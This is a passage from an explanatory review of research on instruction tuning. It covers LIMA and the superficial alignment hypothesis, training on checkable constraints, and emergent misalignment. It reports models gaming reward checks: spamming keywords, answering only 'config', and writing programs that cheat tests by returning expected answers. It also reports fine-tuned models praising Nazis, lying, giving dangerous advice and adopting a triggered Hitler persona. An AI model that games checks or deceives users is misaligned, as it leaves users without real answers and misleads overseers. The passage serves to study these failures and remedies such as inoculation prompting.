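They also tried replacing the solutions with eight trivial, wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. The sums had the right layout but taught no mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the model fine-tuned on these sums reached 69.30%, compared with 60.71% for the model fine-tuned on correct GSM8K solutions and 35.00% for one with no supervised fine-tuning. Misra and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches form and that the model finds the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

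The scoring program accepted only answers in the prescribed format, so the model without fine-tuning may have failed some problems because of formatting. With 32 attempts instead of two, the model trained only by reinforcement learning solved 80.1% of the problems, and the other models' lead shrank to less than ten percentage points. The result also comes from one small model and one set of problems. It doesn't show that errors in training pairs are harmless for open-ended requests, where no program can reward correct answers afterwards.

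### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities during pre-training. To test it, they fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. They chose varied prompts but gave the responses a consistent style.

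Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models from April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. LIMA also tended to do better than a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 pairs. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, 80% of LIMA's answers met the requirements.

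In tests with a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues found that using up to 16 times as many examples from Stack Exchange did not improve the answers. Filtering the examples for quality raised the answers' scores by half a point on a six-point scale. Training on Stack Exchange worked better than training on wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something. They attribute this to the greater variety of Stack Exchange prompts, but acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways.

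Two further results support the hypothesis. Adding 30 conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in longer dialogues from 45.2% to 76.1%, which is hard to explain unless the model could already hold a conversation. LIMA's answers also kept improving during training while its predictions of unseen Stack Exchange text got worse, so the improvement evidently did not come from learning to predict such text more accurately.

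However, the evidence mostly comes from people's ratings of answers to open-ended requests. A clear, well-organised answer will get good ratings even if it would fail a stricter check.

### Reasoning keeps improving with more data

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with correct answers. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The first solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the other model's 0.24%. Judging models by preference can therefore make a small training set look sufficient, because the judge may favor a friendly explanation over a correct result.

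On questions that require combining two facts, the judge did prefer the more accurate model, choosing it 57% of the time and the LIMA model 20%. But Hewitt and colleagues' win rates also come from a language model judge, so they are better evidence that response style changed than that answers were correct.

When Raghavendra and colleagues increased the amount of training data, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while accuracy kept rising with thousands more. For mathematics, coding, instruction following and two-fact questions, they describe the rise as a power law,

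$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where *P* is performance, *D* is the number of examples and *b* is a constant for each model and task. This can only hold over a limited range, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

They also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge, using 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. One model had first learned to answer two-fact questions from older material. After training on the new events, it answered 55% of two-fact questions about them, compared with 37% for a model without the earlier practice. But the scores before that training were already 27% and 12%, so the practice had hardly improved the model's ability to learn new facts. The practice helped much more when the prompt stated the relevant event, with scores of 71% and 34%.

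These results rule out a strict version of the hypothesis, in which a few examples are enough for the best possible performance on any task. They don't show whether the additional examples build a new ability or make an existing one more reliable, because accuracy would rise in either case.

### The hypothesis as a statement about program length

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague terms "knowledge" and "capabilities" with a quantity. They ask how long a program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can use a model for free:

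$$C(T_{\delta} \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_{\theta}) \geq \delta\}$$

*T* is the task, δ the required score, θ the model's parameters, and *P*<sub>θ</sub> a program with access to them. Without θ, the same definition gives the complexity of the task itself. The restated hypothesis is that many tasks would need a very long program without a pre-trained model but need only a short one with it.

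No method can calculate the minimum program length exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. The researchers wrote Python programs that contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a set of weight changes, and measured their length, excluding software libraries. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones, and weight changes among the longest.

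A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 base model to solve 72.2% of GSM8K. Without a program, the three base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6%. For translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Instruction following took more information, and the models reached their best scores on IFEval with programs of a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

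Raghavendra and colleagues' results are compatible with the hypothesis in this framework, because a short program may produce a large improvement while the last few points require far more information. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program the size of a small image file, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after the developers' own instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After the developers' training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. They conclude that pre-training makes good performance possible and later training makes it easy to reach. Part of the effect may come from the training data, which included the GSM8K training problems and examples of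 the kind IFEval tests.

The new definition makes different kinds of evidence comparable, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. The researchers do not say how short a program must be to count as superficial, and they cannot measure how long a program that didn't use a model would have to be. A short program is also not necessarily trivial, because a few hundred bytes can contain a useful algorithm.

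### Where in the network the change lies

By some measures, fine-tuning changes a network most near its end, as one might expect if it only changed the style of the output. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with copies that had received only supervised fine-tuning. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2, the base and tuned models represented the same texts almost identically through the first 56 layers, with a similarity above 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no difference. Similarity fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When the researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model themselves, the attention weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones.

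The largest changes aren't necessarily the most useful. Zhao and colleagues next trained small sets of added weights in only some of the layers. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 scored 37.5% on GSM8K when they trained only the second of its five blocks of layers, and 28% when they trained all five. The smallest model scored 13.5% when they trained only the last block, and 19% when they trained all of them. They conclude that the middle layers combine new information with old, while changes in the last layers tend to overwrite the old information.

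They also exchanged blocks of layers between base and tuned models to find out which ones affect performance. In their example, MMLU scores changed by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, too little to show which layers matter. The gains from training the middle layers were in mathematics and on a test involving toxic language, so they do not show where a model learns to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues cite other work that addresses this more directly. One study found that tuned models pay more attention to the words of the instruction, and another found the features that drive compliance mainly in the final layers.

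Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried training only the final step, which converts the network's last internal vector into token probabilities. The method did poorly on GSM8K for the amount of information it used. Hewitt and colleagues' three rules also act only on token probabilities, yet they were enough to produce passable answers to everyday requests. A model may therefore need only a small change at the output to start answering requests, and deeper changes to get better at mathematics. This interpretation is plausible but not established, because the two experiments used different models and tests.

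### Instruction pairs in pre-training data

Hewitt and colleagues' results would be less surprising if the base models had already trained on instruction-response pairs, so they included OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately added any to its training data. Training on responses alone gave OLMo a win rate of 43.7%, almost the same as Llama's, and every single-task dataset except chess again produced a clear improvement.

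This answers the objection that developers had secretly done the instruction tuning in advance. OLMo could still have seen requests followed by answers, because ordinary web pages contain huge numbers of them. Three-quarters of LIMA's training set came from public websites of this kind. Base models may have learned from forums, manuals and exam papers to connect requests with responses.

The origin of the connection makes little difference to what fine-tuning teaches, since fine-tuning did not have to supply it in either case. The origin matters more for claims about language models in general. To find out whether next-token prediction leads to instruction following without examples of questions and answers, researchers would have to remove those examples from a pre-training corpus, train a model on the rest, and then repeat the experiment with responses alone.

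### Why small networks still need many rules

These findings seem at first to contradict the string-rewriting experiments. A language model can learn to follow instructions from poems, but the networks in those experiments needed several hundred different rules before they could apply a new one, even though the task was only to replace a few letters.

Training on responses alone can bring out a connection between instructions and responses that a model already has, but it can't create one. A new network trained only on string-rewriting outputs, without the rules or inputs, could learn their usual length but nothing about replacement, because the outputs are mostly random letters. It would do no better than chance on Hewitt and colleagues' ranking test, since its training would give it no information about which output goes with a given rule. Llama passed that test 80.4% of the time before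 any tuning.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to a randomly initialised network of Olmo3-7B's design and to the pre-trained version. The best GSM8K score was 1.1% with the random network and 67.6% with the pre-trained one. On IFEval, the figures were 26.6% and 68.5%. The random network probably scored above zero on IFEval because some of the test's requirements are easy to meet by accident.

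Under their definition of complexity, a simple task can still require many training examples. A single line of Python can replace the leftmost occurrence of a string, so string rewriting has very low complexity even without a model. But program length doesn't measure how much data a network needs to find the procedure. A network trained on too few rules learns some other procedure that fits them instead of the general one.

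Pre-trained models can have the same difficulty when a task requires them to combine skills they haven't yet connected. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B could already replace words and shift letters, but still needed many different instructions to learn to combine replacement with encryption. The number of instructions a model needs therefore probably depends on both the task and how much of it the model can already do.

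Damaging the pairs used to fine-tune a pre-trained model shows only what fine-tuning has to add, which may be very little for everyday requests. Training a small network from scratch instead shows what it takes to learn the connection between instructions and outcomes in the first place. A chat assistant learns most of that connection in pre-training, so if the need for varied instructions carries over to language, it may apply mainly to the requests and answers in the pre-training text.

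## Checkable constraints as training and as test

A base model can learn from pre-training how people answer everyday requests, but some requests add a synthetic rule that almost no existing text obeys. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. Ordinary recipes teach a model what goes into tiramisu, but they repeat words such as "the" and "and".

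A short program can check the constraint. It splits the answer into lower-case words, stores them in a list called `words`, and evaluates `len(words) == len(set(words))`. A set keeps one copy of each word, so the two lengths are equal only if no word occurs twice. In string rewriting, a program computes the single correct output. Here the program cannot write the recipe, but it can check whether an answer complies, and countless answers do, including the single word "Tiramisu".

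### Learning from a checked outcome

Supervised fine-tuning on this request would need a recipe that already obeys the rule. Training would raise the probability of every word in that recipe, and nothing in the example would mark the lack of repetition as the point. RLVR needs only the request and the checking program, and it increases the expected reward of the model's own answers:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

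Here *x* is the request with its constraints, *y* an answer sampled from the model, and *r* the program's score. Pyatkin and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt, 16 in their runs. Standard GRPO calculates a weight for each answer by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers score 1 and the rest score 0, each successful answer gets a weight of about 1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. Training then makes the successful answers more likely. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

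The method therefore depends on the model succeeding occasionally. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested two fine-tuned models on IFEval and found that the success rate was over 20% higher with 64 attempts than with one. The models could already produce many compliant answers, so reinforcement learning may mostly make an existing ability more reliable.

A demonstration teaches the model everything in the reference answer, good or bad, while a check teaches only the property that the program measures, so the rest of the answer can change.

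### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

IFEval, published in 2023, has 541 prompts built from 25 types of constraint, such as word limits and required keywords. By 2025, even some models with two billion parameters scored above 80%, and developers had begun to train on the same constraint types. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had learned to follow these 25 types of constraint but not constraints in general.

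To find out, they built IFBench from 58 other types of constraint. Its 300 prompts add these constraints to unpublished requests from real users, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question, and another allows only words whose lengths are prime numbers. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%.

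The drop reflects the difficulty of the constraints as well as overfitting, because the researchers deliberately chose hard ones. Writing only words of prime length is harder than staying under a word limit, whatever a model has trained on. One of their training experiments controlled for this better by keeping the constraint types the same and changing only the numbers. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on limits of 1 to 20. It did consistently worse on IFEval than a model trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test range did as well as the second model, and often better.

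### Training on constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 further constraint types for training, a set they call IFTrain. They attached these and the IFEval types to requests from an existing fine-tuning collection, and kept a list of conflicts so that no prompt contained contradictory constraints. The reward for an answer to a prompt with *n* constraints is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

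where *v*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the answer meets constraint *i* and 0 if it does not, and *m*<sub>i</sub> and *w*<sub>i</sub> are a multiplier and a weight. Suppose a recipe must repeat no word, mention espresso and have at least 30 words, and every multiplier and weight is 1. A 20-word recipe that meets the first two constraints earns 2. So does a list of 20 different nouns that includes "espresso".

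The main experiment used Tülu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training started from a checkpoint that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Released Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
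| Checkpoint after constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

The paper's introduction gives the last IFBench score as 45.9. Its tables consistently give 44.6 and list 45.9 as the score of a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so 44.6 is probably correct.

Some of IFBench's 58 constraints are also less new to the trained model than that number suggests. One, which requires a keyword as a particular word of a particular sentence, also appears in IFTrain. Others are similar to IFTrain constraints, such as IFBench's requirement of ten palindromes where IFTrain requires one. But the score on IFBench's word-level constraints rose from 7.0 to 48.1, which is too much for the one shared constraint alone to explain.

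The researchers also compared GRPO with preference training on pairs of a compliant and a non-compliant answer, using the same prompts and checking programs. Compliant answers were hard to obtain, since even the best of the five models that supplied them met every constraint on only 26% of prompts. Starting from the same checkpoint, GRPO scored 89.65 on IFEval and preference training scored 79.67. On IFBench they scored 30.6 and 29.3, a gap smaller than the standard error of about 2.6 points for a score near 30 on 300 prompts. GRPO was clearly better for familiar constraints, but this comparison does not show that it transfers better to new ones.

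Training on constraints has since become a stage in published recipes for chat models. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a larger model writes prompts with two to six constraints each, along with a Python function to check each constraint. The stage raised five of the six reported scores by 3.2 to 24.7 points and lowered the sixth by 1.2.

### Which changes to the training set helped

Pyatkin and colleagues got the best results on IFBench and IFEval by training on prompts with up to five or six constraints, even though IFBench prompts have at most two and IFEval prompts at most three. Mixing prompt formats also helped. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 54.8 on ordinary IFBench prompts when some of its training prompts asked it to rewrite an earlier answer to fit a constraint, compared with 45.9 when it trained only on single requests.

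Adding more IFEval constraint types to IFTrain raised IFEval scores but made less difference on IFBench. Training on more constraints of a familiar kind seems to have helped the model little with unfamiliar ones, as with the string-rewriting networks that trained on one restricted family of rules.

Leaving the whole category of length or keyword constraints out of training lowered IFEval scores the most, while leaving out constraints on upper and lower case or on format barely changed them. This could mean that practice on some categories carries over to others. But the starting checkpoint already scored 82.9 on case and 94.2 on format, compared with 68.6 on length, so the model may have had less to learn about case and format.

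### Compliance without an answer

Constraint training improved the Tülu model's compliance but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points. GPT-4.1 also judged how well the answers met each request once the constraint was removed from it, and rated the model higher before constraint training than after.

In one example, the prompt contains a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also requires at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords and at least six highlighted passages. No part of the reward depends on the question about the shop. The trained model wrote the keywords in bold over and over and never mentioned flowers, which Pyatkin and colleagues call over-optimisation.

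*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in five set-ups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Constraint training raised average compliance on IFBench from 26.98 to 44.93, but the average quality of the answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since a recipe without repeated words will probably be worse. But quality also fell, by 1.26 points on average, on prompts where the model complied both before and after training. In one of these, the model had to explain what a piece of code does without using any word more than five times. The original model did this in three sentences, but the trained model answered only "config".

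The answers shrink gradually. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and measured the median length of its answers to held-out prompts. The median fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, by which time the reward had reached its maximum, and to 18 after 390.

### Rewarding the answer as well

Pyatkin and colleagues propose adding a second signal from a preference model, which scores how much people would like an answer. If *V* is the reward for constraints and *S* the preference score, the final reward is

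$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > \alpha \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \leq \alpha \\ V & \text{if } V \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

They set α to 7, about the average preference score. If each constraint is worth 1, a poor answer that meets three constraints earns 2.5. A good answer that meets two earns 3, but a good answer that meets only one earns 2. The preference signal can therefore make up for one missed constraint but not two.

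With this reward, the Tülu model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench. It recovered most of the lost answer quality but kept less than a quarter of the IFBench gain. It trained for only 1,100 steps, so shorter training may explain part of the difference.

Yoon and colleagues looked for a remedy that needs no second model. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer *y* given a request *x* and constraints *c* satisfies

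$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The checking program represents the first factor, whether the answer meets the constraints. The usual reward has no term for the second, how plausible the answer is as a response to the request alone. The model before reinforcement learning assigns a probability to every text, so it can be used to estimate the second factor.

Rewarding that probability directly taught the 1.7-billion-parameter model to repeat predictable phrases. Its answers more than tripled in length, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The researchers' method, CALIF, therefore uses two reference answers from the original model, one written with the constraint and one without. A compliant answer earns a bonus of 0.1 if its probability lies between theirs, and nothing if it is more probable than both. On average, compliance rose to 34.64 and quality stayed at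 4.59.

CALIF retained about 43% of the compliance gain from ordinary constraint training. Both remedies lost more than half of the gain on IFBench, so much of that gain probably depended on leaving out the content that makes a constraint hard to meet.

### Constraints that code cannot check

A short program can't tell whether an email sounds friendly, so VerIF, the method of Peng and colleagues, uses code only to check length, format and keywords. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges everything else, such as style and content. The reward is the average of two scores, one from the code and one from the model. Each score is 1 only if the answer meets every constraint checked that way.

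The researchers first tested two kinds of checker, code and the language model QwQ-32B, on pairs of answers where one violated a constraint. When the violation concerned length, format or keywords, code picked the better answer in 60.6% of cases and QwQ-32B in 31.5%. When it concerned style or content, code did so in 13.2% of cases and QwQ-32B in 48.1%. The two combined picked the better answer in 58.1% of all cases, so even the combined reward often failed to identify it.

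To build training data, a language model read existing answers and described constraints that they already met. The researchers added these constraints to the original requests and discarded the answers. Impossible combinations are rare because the constraints came from real answers. The resulting 22,000 prompts have 6.2 constraints each on average. Training an earlier Tülu 3 checkpoint on them raised its strict IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5 and its score on CFBench, a broader test of constraints, from 63 to 72. When only code checked the constraints, about 78% of them went ungraded, and IFEval rose to 74.7 but CFBench fell to 59.

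VerIF also raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 7.9 to 22.0. The checkpoint had not yet had any preference training and had more room to improve, so the gain does not prove that judged constraints prevent over-optimisation. A second model's score fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

Goldstein and colleagues provide a closer comparison. Their training set, LIFT-Train, consists of prompts for documents on a given topic, with constraints on what each section must cover. A language model judges whether answers meet these constraints, and its judgments make up most of the reward. Answers stayed between 389 and 533.5 words throughout training. Length also did not collapse with a version that used IFTrain's plain prompt style, which supports the view that checking the content prevented the collapse.

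### Compliance scores in 2026

The best IFBench scores have risen well above 50%. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute that created the benchmark, listed Grok 4.20 at 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1% and GPT-5.5 at 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the top in general capability. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, removed IFBench from its overall index because the benchmark no longer separated the strongest models well enough. The top score has hardly changed since, with Grok 4.3 leading Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* at 83.3% in late November.

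A high score does not necessarily mean a better assistant. Yoon and colleagues found that current models with higher compliance on IFBench tended to give worse answers. When one request required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed. Three judge models gave this reply an average of 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

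Models still have much room to improve on harder tests. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads one to three IFBench constraints over conversations of four to ten user turns and keeps only tasks that a strong model solved within eight attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 14 models, meeting every constraint in 48.4% of tasks. The average was 25.1%. Letting Qwen3.5-27B reason first raised its score from 22.3% to 37.6%, but made its answers several times as long.

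The average pass rate was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Conversation length had no measurable effect. If failures were independent, a model that met a single constraint a third of the time would meet three only about 4% of the time. The actual decline was smaller, perhaps partly because the filter removed combinations that even a strong model could not satisfy. Xu and colleagues also tested requirements such as a tone or a persona, using language models as judges. The models met 90.6% of these, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest.

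LIFT's benchmark includes newer models, and their scores depend on how much of the text a constraint covers. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when each constraint concerned one section of a document and 0.71 when all of them applied to the whole text. Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.88 and 0.65, and Kimi K3, which had the best overall result, averaged 0.95 and 0.84. However, the much weaker GPT-5 nano matched GPT-5.5's 0.71 on whole-text constraints. No program checked the prompts for contradictions between constraints, so some of the difficulty may come from prompts that no answer can satisfy.

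### Transfer to other kinds of instruction

Practice with checkable constraints transfers poorly to other kinds of instructions. Yoon and colleagues used three benchmarks in which a language model grades answers against lists of criteria. Across five models and nine measures, ordinary constraint training improved 14 of 45 scores, while CALIF improved 40. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) reports that gains were mostly in following constraints on format, punctuation and length, and were limited where compliance depended on knowledge, such as knowledge of a language.

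Goldstein and colleagues got a similar result on two of these benchmarks. Training Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain raised its IFBench score by 16 points but lowered its AdvancedIF score by 1.8 and its ComplexBench score by 0.8. Training on LIFT-Train raised the latter two scores by only 0.9 and 0.3 points, although it nearly doubled the score on LIFT's own benchmark. Checking the content protected the model from over-optimisation, but drafting documents to meet given requirements seems to have taught it little about other requests.

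Criteria written by experts transferred better. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, training on tasks with such criteria raised a four-billion-parameter model's score by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and by 10.1 on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. The tasks had a median of 19 criteria each, and the researchers suggest that the model learned to keep track of many requirements at once. The criteria also cover much more of what a user wants than a word count does.

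This evidence supports the argument that simple rules capture the core of instruction following in one respect. Training on more varied constraints, numbers and combinations helped pre-trained models follow constraints they had not seen before, much as more varied rules helped small networks. But a constraint specifies only part of what the user wants, so a model can learn to satisfy it while neglecting the request itself. Experiments on string rewriting cannot reveal this failure, however many rules they include, because each rule specifies the entire output and a network that passes the check has done the task.

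## What the pairs teach beyond carrying out the instruction

A model trained to satisfy constraints can pass every check while ignoring the question. Training on reference responses has a similar weakness, because any disposition that produces the same responses fits the pairs equally well. For example, a model that obeys the user and a model that writes what a helpful website would contain both answer a request for a tiramisu recipe with a tiramisu recipe. They would differ only on unusual requests, such as one for a recipe with a deliberate mistake.

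### Insecure code without comment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on pairs in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. The user doesn't ask for the flaw, and the assistant doesn't mention it. The set contains 6,000 requests, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the tuned model showed what is called emergent misalignment: it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

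How often the model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. It did so about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports these figures and repeats the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained separate copies of each model on insecure and secure code, then had the copies complete 240 sentence openings. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun and pulling the trigger.

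GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so in both training runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. The models evidently learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned more broadly as training continued. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers found a checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the coding task but was not significantly more misaligned than its secure counterpart.

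Training on data other than code can also cause misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training GPT-4o on wrong advice in other fields caused more misalignment than training it on insecure code, and that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than absurd advice did.

### The same code in answer to a teaching request

Betley and colleagues included two controls. The first kept the main experiment's requests but paired them with secure code. The second kept the insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned.

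The teaching control is more informative because its training responses were identical to those in the main experiment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that models trained on the teaching requests wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original pairs, but only the original pairs taught the wider misbehaviour. In the original pairs, the assistant harms a user who asked for working code, so a model can fit them by becoming an assistant that harms people. In the teaching pairs, the assistant does what the user asked, so a model that already follows instructions has to change little to fit them.

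Tan and colleagues propose that a less surprising response puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The loss function shows why. If a model gives the correct token a probability of *p*, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score (the number that the network converts into a probability) is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s} = p - 1$$

Suppose the token that introduces a security flaw has a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary request and 0.9 after a request for a flawed example. The push on its score is then 0.99 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

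The direction of the change may differ as well as its size. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) calculated how individual examples would move some of the parameters of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Examples from the same set tended to move them in similar directions, while examples from different sets often moved them in unrelated or opposite ones. But Giordani first subtracted an average from the results. If that average covered both sets, this removed what they had in common and could make a modest difference look like opposition. The experiment shows that the instruction changes what a model learns from the same code, but it is weaker evidence that the two sets teach opposite things.

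Giordani also argues that training on insecure code mostly erodes earlier safety training. The base model and the misaligned model both assigned a much higher probability to a harmful answer than the instruction-tuned model did. On this account, the pairs bring back behavior from pre-training, much as training on a single task can bring out instruction following. Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-aligned models deteriorated more, which is consistent with this, although they note that those models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

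The teaching request did not prevent misalignment in every model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching set, then put ordinary questions inside a note about preparing class materials, which stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. With the note, the share of misaligned answers rose from almost zero to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o reached only 0.3%. For GPT-4.1, at least, the teaching request partly determined where the misbehaviour appeared.

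### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting deliberately uses the same principle. Developers explicitly ask for an unwanted trait in the training prompts, then leave that instruction out when the model is in use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the same time as Tan and colleagues and also called their paper *Inoculation Prompting*.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. The table shows how the model answered other questions when the test prompt included an instruction to be concise.

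| Training prompt | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 96% |

With a neutral training prompt, the model learned both traits together. When the training prompt asked for one trait, the trained model mostly showed only the other, even though no training example demonstrated that trait alone. But the result depends on the test prompt. When the test prompt didn't ask for concise answers, only 35% of the first inoculated model's answers were in capitalised English.

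The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced it for insecure code and for two other datasets, one of which contained nothing more harmful than unusual tastes in art and music. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate of emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to 3%. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a drop from around 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

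Wichers and colleagues applied the method to cheating by training Qwen-2-7B, a base model, on programs that pass the one visible test by returning its expected answer. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model cheated less and solved more problems properly. With two of the four prompts, it did better than before training, although all its training programs were cheats. The researchers suggest that it learned to follow instructions and write valid Python from these examples without learning to cheat.

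One explanation is that the added instruction turns a bad response into an obedient one. A further experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this, showing that the prompt has to make the response expected. They first taught a model that an assistant called Alice speaks German. The prompt "You are Alice" then worked as an inoculation against German, but it had no such effect on a model that hadn't been taught about Alice.

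Instruction-following doesn't explain every effect of a training prompt, though. Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on number lists written by a copy of the model that had been told to love owls. This made the trained model name the owl as its favourite animal more often. A training prompt expressing hatred of owls prevented this, but one expressing love of birds did not. The prompt seems to have worked because it mentioned owls, regardless of the attitude it expressed.

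Finding a good prompt can be difficult. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. But "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against flattery than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often fail to draw out the unwanted trait, perhaps because models refuse harmful requests.

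Inoculation can also make a model more likely to comply with requests for the unwanted behaviour, as it did in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. Suppressing a fault does not always produce the desired behaviour. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim.

### Suppressed behaviour that returns

Inoculated models can still show the suppressed trait when something in the prompt resembles their training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a set containing 90 answers, all in an unusual format, that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When asked for its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten more copies with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the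 persona almost disappeared when they were tested without the prompt but returned nearly every time with it. It also returned in many cases when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although a model following that instruction would not adopt the persona.

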